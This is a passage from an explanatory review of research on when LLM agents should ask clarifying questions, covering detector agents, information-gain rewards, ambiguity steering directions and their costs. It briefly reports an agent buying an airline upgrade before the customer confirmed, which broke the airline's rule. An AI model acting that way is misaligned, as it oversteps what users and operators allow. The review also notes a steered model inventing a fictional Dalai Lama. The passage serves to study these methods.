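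Accounts of the paper differ on which system the 70.4% belongs to. A summary of *Ask or Assume?* on the website Science to Startup gives it for a single agent that knew the description was incomplete and had to ask questions before starting. If that is correct, requiring questions worked as well as a separate detector on these tasks, though it would be a nuisance when requests are complete. Vaughan's version fits better with the paper's revised abstract, which says that the system closes the gap with agents that have full instructions.

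With Claude, the two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each. It solved 76.9% of the tasks where it didn't ask, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of them. These figures and the overall success rates imply that where the system did ask, it solved about 66% of the tasks and the agent that couldn't ask solved about 44%. The system therefore asked mostly where the missing details made a difference. Kimi asked on 87% of tasks, averaging 8.71 questions, and had the same overall success rate.

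Every task description in the test was missing details, so when Claude didn't ask, it is more likely that it could find or infer what it needed than that the task was already clear, as Vaughan describes it. Edwards and Schuster report that the system asks more on complex tasks than on simple ones. This is sensible if complex tasks depend more on the missing details, but a detector that responded only to difficulty would behave the same way. Testing the detector on difficult problems with complete descriptions would show whether it can distinguish difficulty from missing details.

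With the detector, the agent also asked its questions earlier. With Claude, the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it may already have built a solution on the wrong reading. The two-agent system asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle. Timing matters even more for actions that are hard to undo, because a question asked after the subscription is gone can't prevent the loss.

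*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models tended to answer too early, and that their performance fell as conversations got longer. It proposes ClarifyAgent, which divides the work further by splitting clarification into perception, forecasting, tracking and planning. The models handled ambiguity more reliably with ClarifyAgent.

### A reward for informative questions

A detector that relies on prompting is only as good as the model's existing judgement. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains that judgement instead. It adds a small model, the clarifier, which reads the conversation after each tool call and either asks the user one question or stays silent. During training, the clarifier's reward for a question is:

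reward = log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)

The first term measures the probability the model gives to the user's true goal after hearing the answer, and the second measures the probability it gave before. Suppose the user wants to cancel the news subscription, and the model gives that goal a probability of 0.5. If it asks "News or music?" and the answer raises the probability to 1, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If it asks "Anything else?" and the user says no, the probability stays at 0.5 and the reward is zero. If a confusing exchange lowers the probability to 0.25, the reward is −1 bit. The reward for not asking is always zero, so the model does best when it asks only if it expects the answer to help.

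The reward also distinguishes ambiguity from difficulty. If the user has one gym membership and the gym's website keeps failing, the goal is already clear, so the agent gets no reward for asking what the user meant.

No model can list every goal a real user might have. The researchers therefore write the true goal as a sentence and measure how well the model predicts that sentence by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. In their example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay with a particular gift card. The average starts at −3.26. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowers it to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how the customer wants to pay reveals the gift card and raises the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This means the probability of a typical token in the goal rises from about 3.8% to 7.3%.

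This way of measuring belief gives larger rewards for details that are harder to guess, whether or not they matter more. A gift card number consists of several unpredictable tokens, so learning it earns a large reward. In a goal of 40 tokens, learning that the user means "news" and not "music" might raise the probability of one token from 0.5 to 1, which adds only 0.017 to the average. Yet that word determines which subscription the agent cancels. Like entropy, the reward measures how much the model learns but doesn't account for the harm a wrong guess would do.

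In early training, a cooperative simulated user responded to vague questions by revealing more of the goal, so the clarifier learned to keep asking whether there was anything to add. The researchers replaced this user with a stricter one that answered vague questions with "No, that's all" and gave details only in reply to specific questions.

They trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks from tau-bench, then tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, averaged over the two kinds of task.

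| Clarifier | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained only on belief after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user explains everything at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

With the trained clarifier, the agent did almost as well as when the user explained everything at the start. But even a full explanation raised its success rate by only 2.6 points, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information, and better questions can't fix those.

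The fourth row is puzzling. Training compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation. They all start from the same belief, so subtracting it shouldn't change which question scores best. The subtraction can matter mainly when a question is compared with staying silent. The five-point gap between the version in the fourth row and the full reward may therefore be partly due to chance, especially as one airline task accounts for two points of the airline success rate.

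The results for other agents are more convincing. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. Success increased for every agent on both retail and airline tasks. The reported gain of 3.7 points gives the 50 airline tasks as much total weight as the 115 retail tasks. Counting every task equally reduces the gain to about 2.6 points. The benefit over an untrained clarifier varied. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters achieved nearly the same success rate as the trained one (39.6% against 39.7%) but asked almost four times as many questions.

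The clarifier produces a question only after a tool call, so the agent may already have done something it shouldn't, and better questions can't correct that. In one airline task, a customer asks for a cabin upgrade for up to $600 without saying whether the limit applies to the upgrade or the whole booking. The agent buys the upgrade before the clarifier asks about the limit. The purchase turns out to be within budget, but the agent has broken the airline's rule that the customer must confirm first.

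Suri and colleagues also trained models to ask, but based the reward on which tool parameters were still open. The information-gain reward can cover preferences that no parameter represents, but it requires the user's true goal for every training task, which developers have in a simulation but seldom have for real users.

### Directions in a model's activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. If some pattern in these numbers tracks ambiguity, a developer might detect or change it without asking the model anything. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) looks for such patterns by comparing pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is ambiguous, such as "John and Anna are married", and the other settles the meaning, such as "John and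 Anna are married to each other".

They used 907 pairs, divided into four kinds of ambiguity. For each kind, they asked the model whether each sentence was ambiguous, recorded the activations at each layer, and averaged the differences:

ambiguity direction = average of (activations for the ambiguous sentence − activations for the clear one)

Much of what the two sentences share cancels out, and averaging reduces the influence of particular words. To test a direction, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it read, a technique called steering. They checked whether this made the model more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous, and whether the effect was stronger on sentences that were actually ambiguous. The effect was only slightly stronger on those sentences, and the most selective directions were usually in the lower-middle layers.

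Steering can also create unfounded doubts. When a model was asked what year the current Dalai Lama was born, it answered correctly with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With an ambiguity direction added, it called the question slightly ambiguous, invented a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 4.

For a more lasting effect, Nikas and colleagues developed a training method called DART. It trains a model to answer questions correctly while penalising changes to its activations that point away from the ambiguity directions:

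loss = (1 − λ) × error on the answer + λ × (size of the changes outside the ambiguity directions)²

Here λ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The more likely the model is to be right, the more the penalty counts relative to learning the answer.

The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, on AmbigQA. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of zero. Usefulness measures how well the confidence supports decisions about when to trust an answer, and higher is better.

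| Method | Calibration error | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 |

DART removed most of the calibration error, but so did ordinary fine-tuning. The ambiguity directions account for less than a tenth of the total reduction, and usefulness hardly changed. The directions did lower the error more than random ones, both here and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, but it's less clear that they did so by adding information about ambiguity. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found representations of ambiguity itself, and that they did not compare the directions with representations of uncertainty or difficulty.

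The improvements were generally smaller for stated confidence, which is the only kind available to many users of commercial models. Simple recalibration, which adjusts the scores without changing the model, also reduced the error substantially.

### Putting ambiguity back into one score

DART uses ambiguity to improve a single confidence score. Whether this helps an agent depends on what the score measures and what the agent can do with it.

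If the score estimates the overall probability of success, accounting for ambiguity makes it more accurate, which helps an agent that can only act or stop. An agent that can also ask still can't tell from the score when to ask, because the case with two subscriptions and the case of the gym with the unreliable website would again get the same score.

On AmbigQA, the training may not lower the score for ambiguous requests. Nikas and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches any annotated answer, and an ambiguous question has a different annotated answer for each meaning. A model can therefore be right without knowing which meaning the user intended. By this standard, a perfectly calibrated agent would report 0.98 for cancelling either of the two subscriptions.

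A developer could keep the signals separate by measuring how far the model's activations for a request lie along an ambiguity direction and reporting this next to the confidence score. Nikas and colleagues did not test this use. The directions might also miss many of the ambiguities that agents encounter, because they were derived from sentences that are ambiguous on their own. For example, "Cancel my subscription" is ambiguous only if the user has more than one subscription.

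### Cost, access and evidence

The table compares the three methods with asking for two scores in one prompt.

| Method | Extra cost in use | Access needed | How the signal affects the action | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores in one prompt | A longer response at each step | Any model | A threshold triggers a question | Mixed results with five models on shopping and household tasks |
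| Separate detector | A second agent that follows the work | Any model | The detector can prompt a question during the task | About 8 points more success than one agent, with two models |
| Information-gain reward | One call to a small model after each tool call | A clarifier the developer can train, and tasks with known goals | The clarifier asks the user directly, but only after a tool call | About 3 points more success across five agents |
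| Ambiguity directions | Very little after training | The model's weights and activations | None tested | Better calibration on question answering |

The evidence that separation itself helps is strongest for the separate detector, because its main comparison was with a single agent that was also told to look for gaps. The detector also works with commercial models whose internals are closed. The trained clarifier takes less computation to run and doesn't require access to the agent's weights, but someone has to build training tasks in which the user's goal is known. Ambiguity directions would take the least computation to read at each step, but no experiment has yet used them to decide when an agent should ask. The experiments used different tasks and models, so the methods can't be ranked by comparing their gains.

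None of these designs guarantees that the agent asks a question before it takes the harmful action. To guarantee this, the surrounding software would have to run the check before any step that is hard to undo, and hold the step until the user answers.
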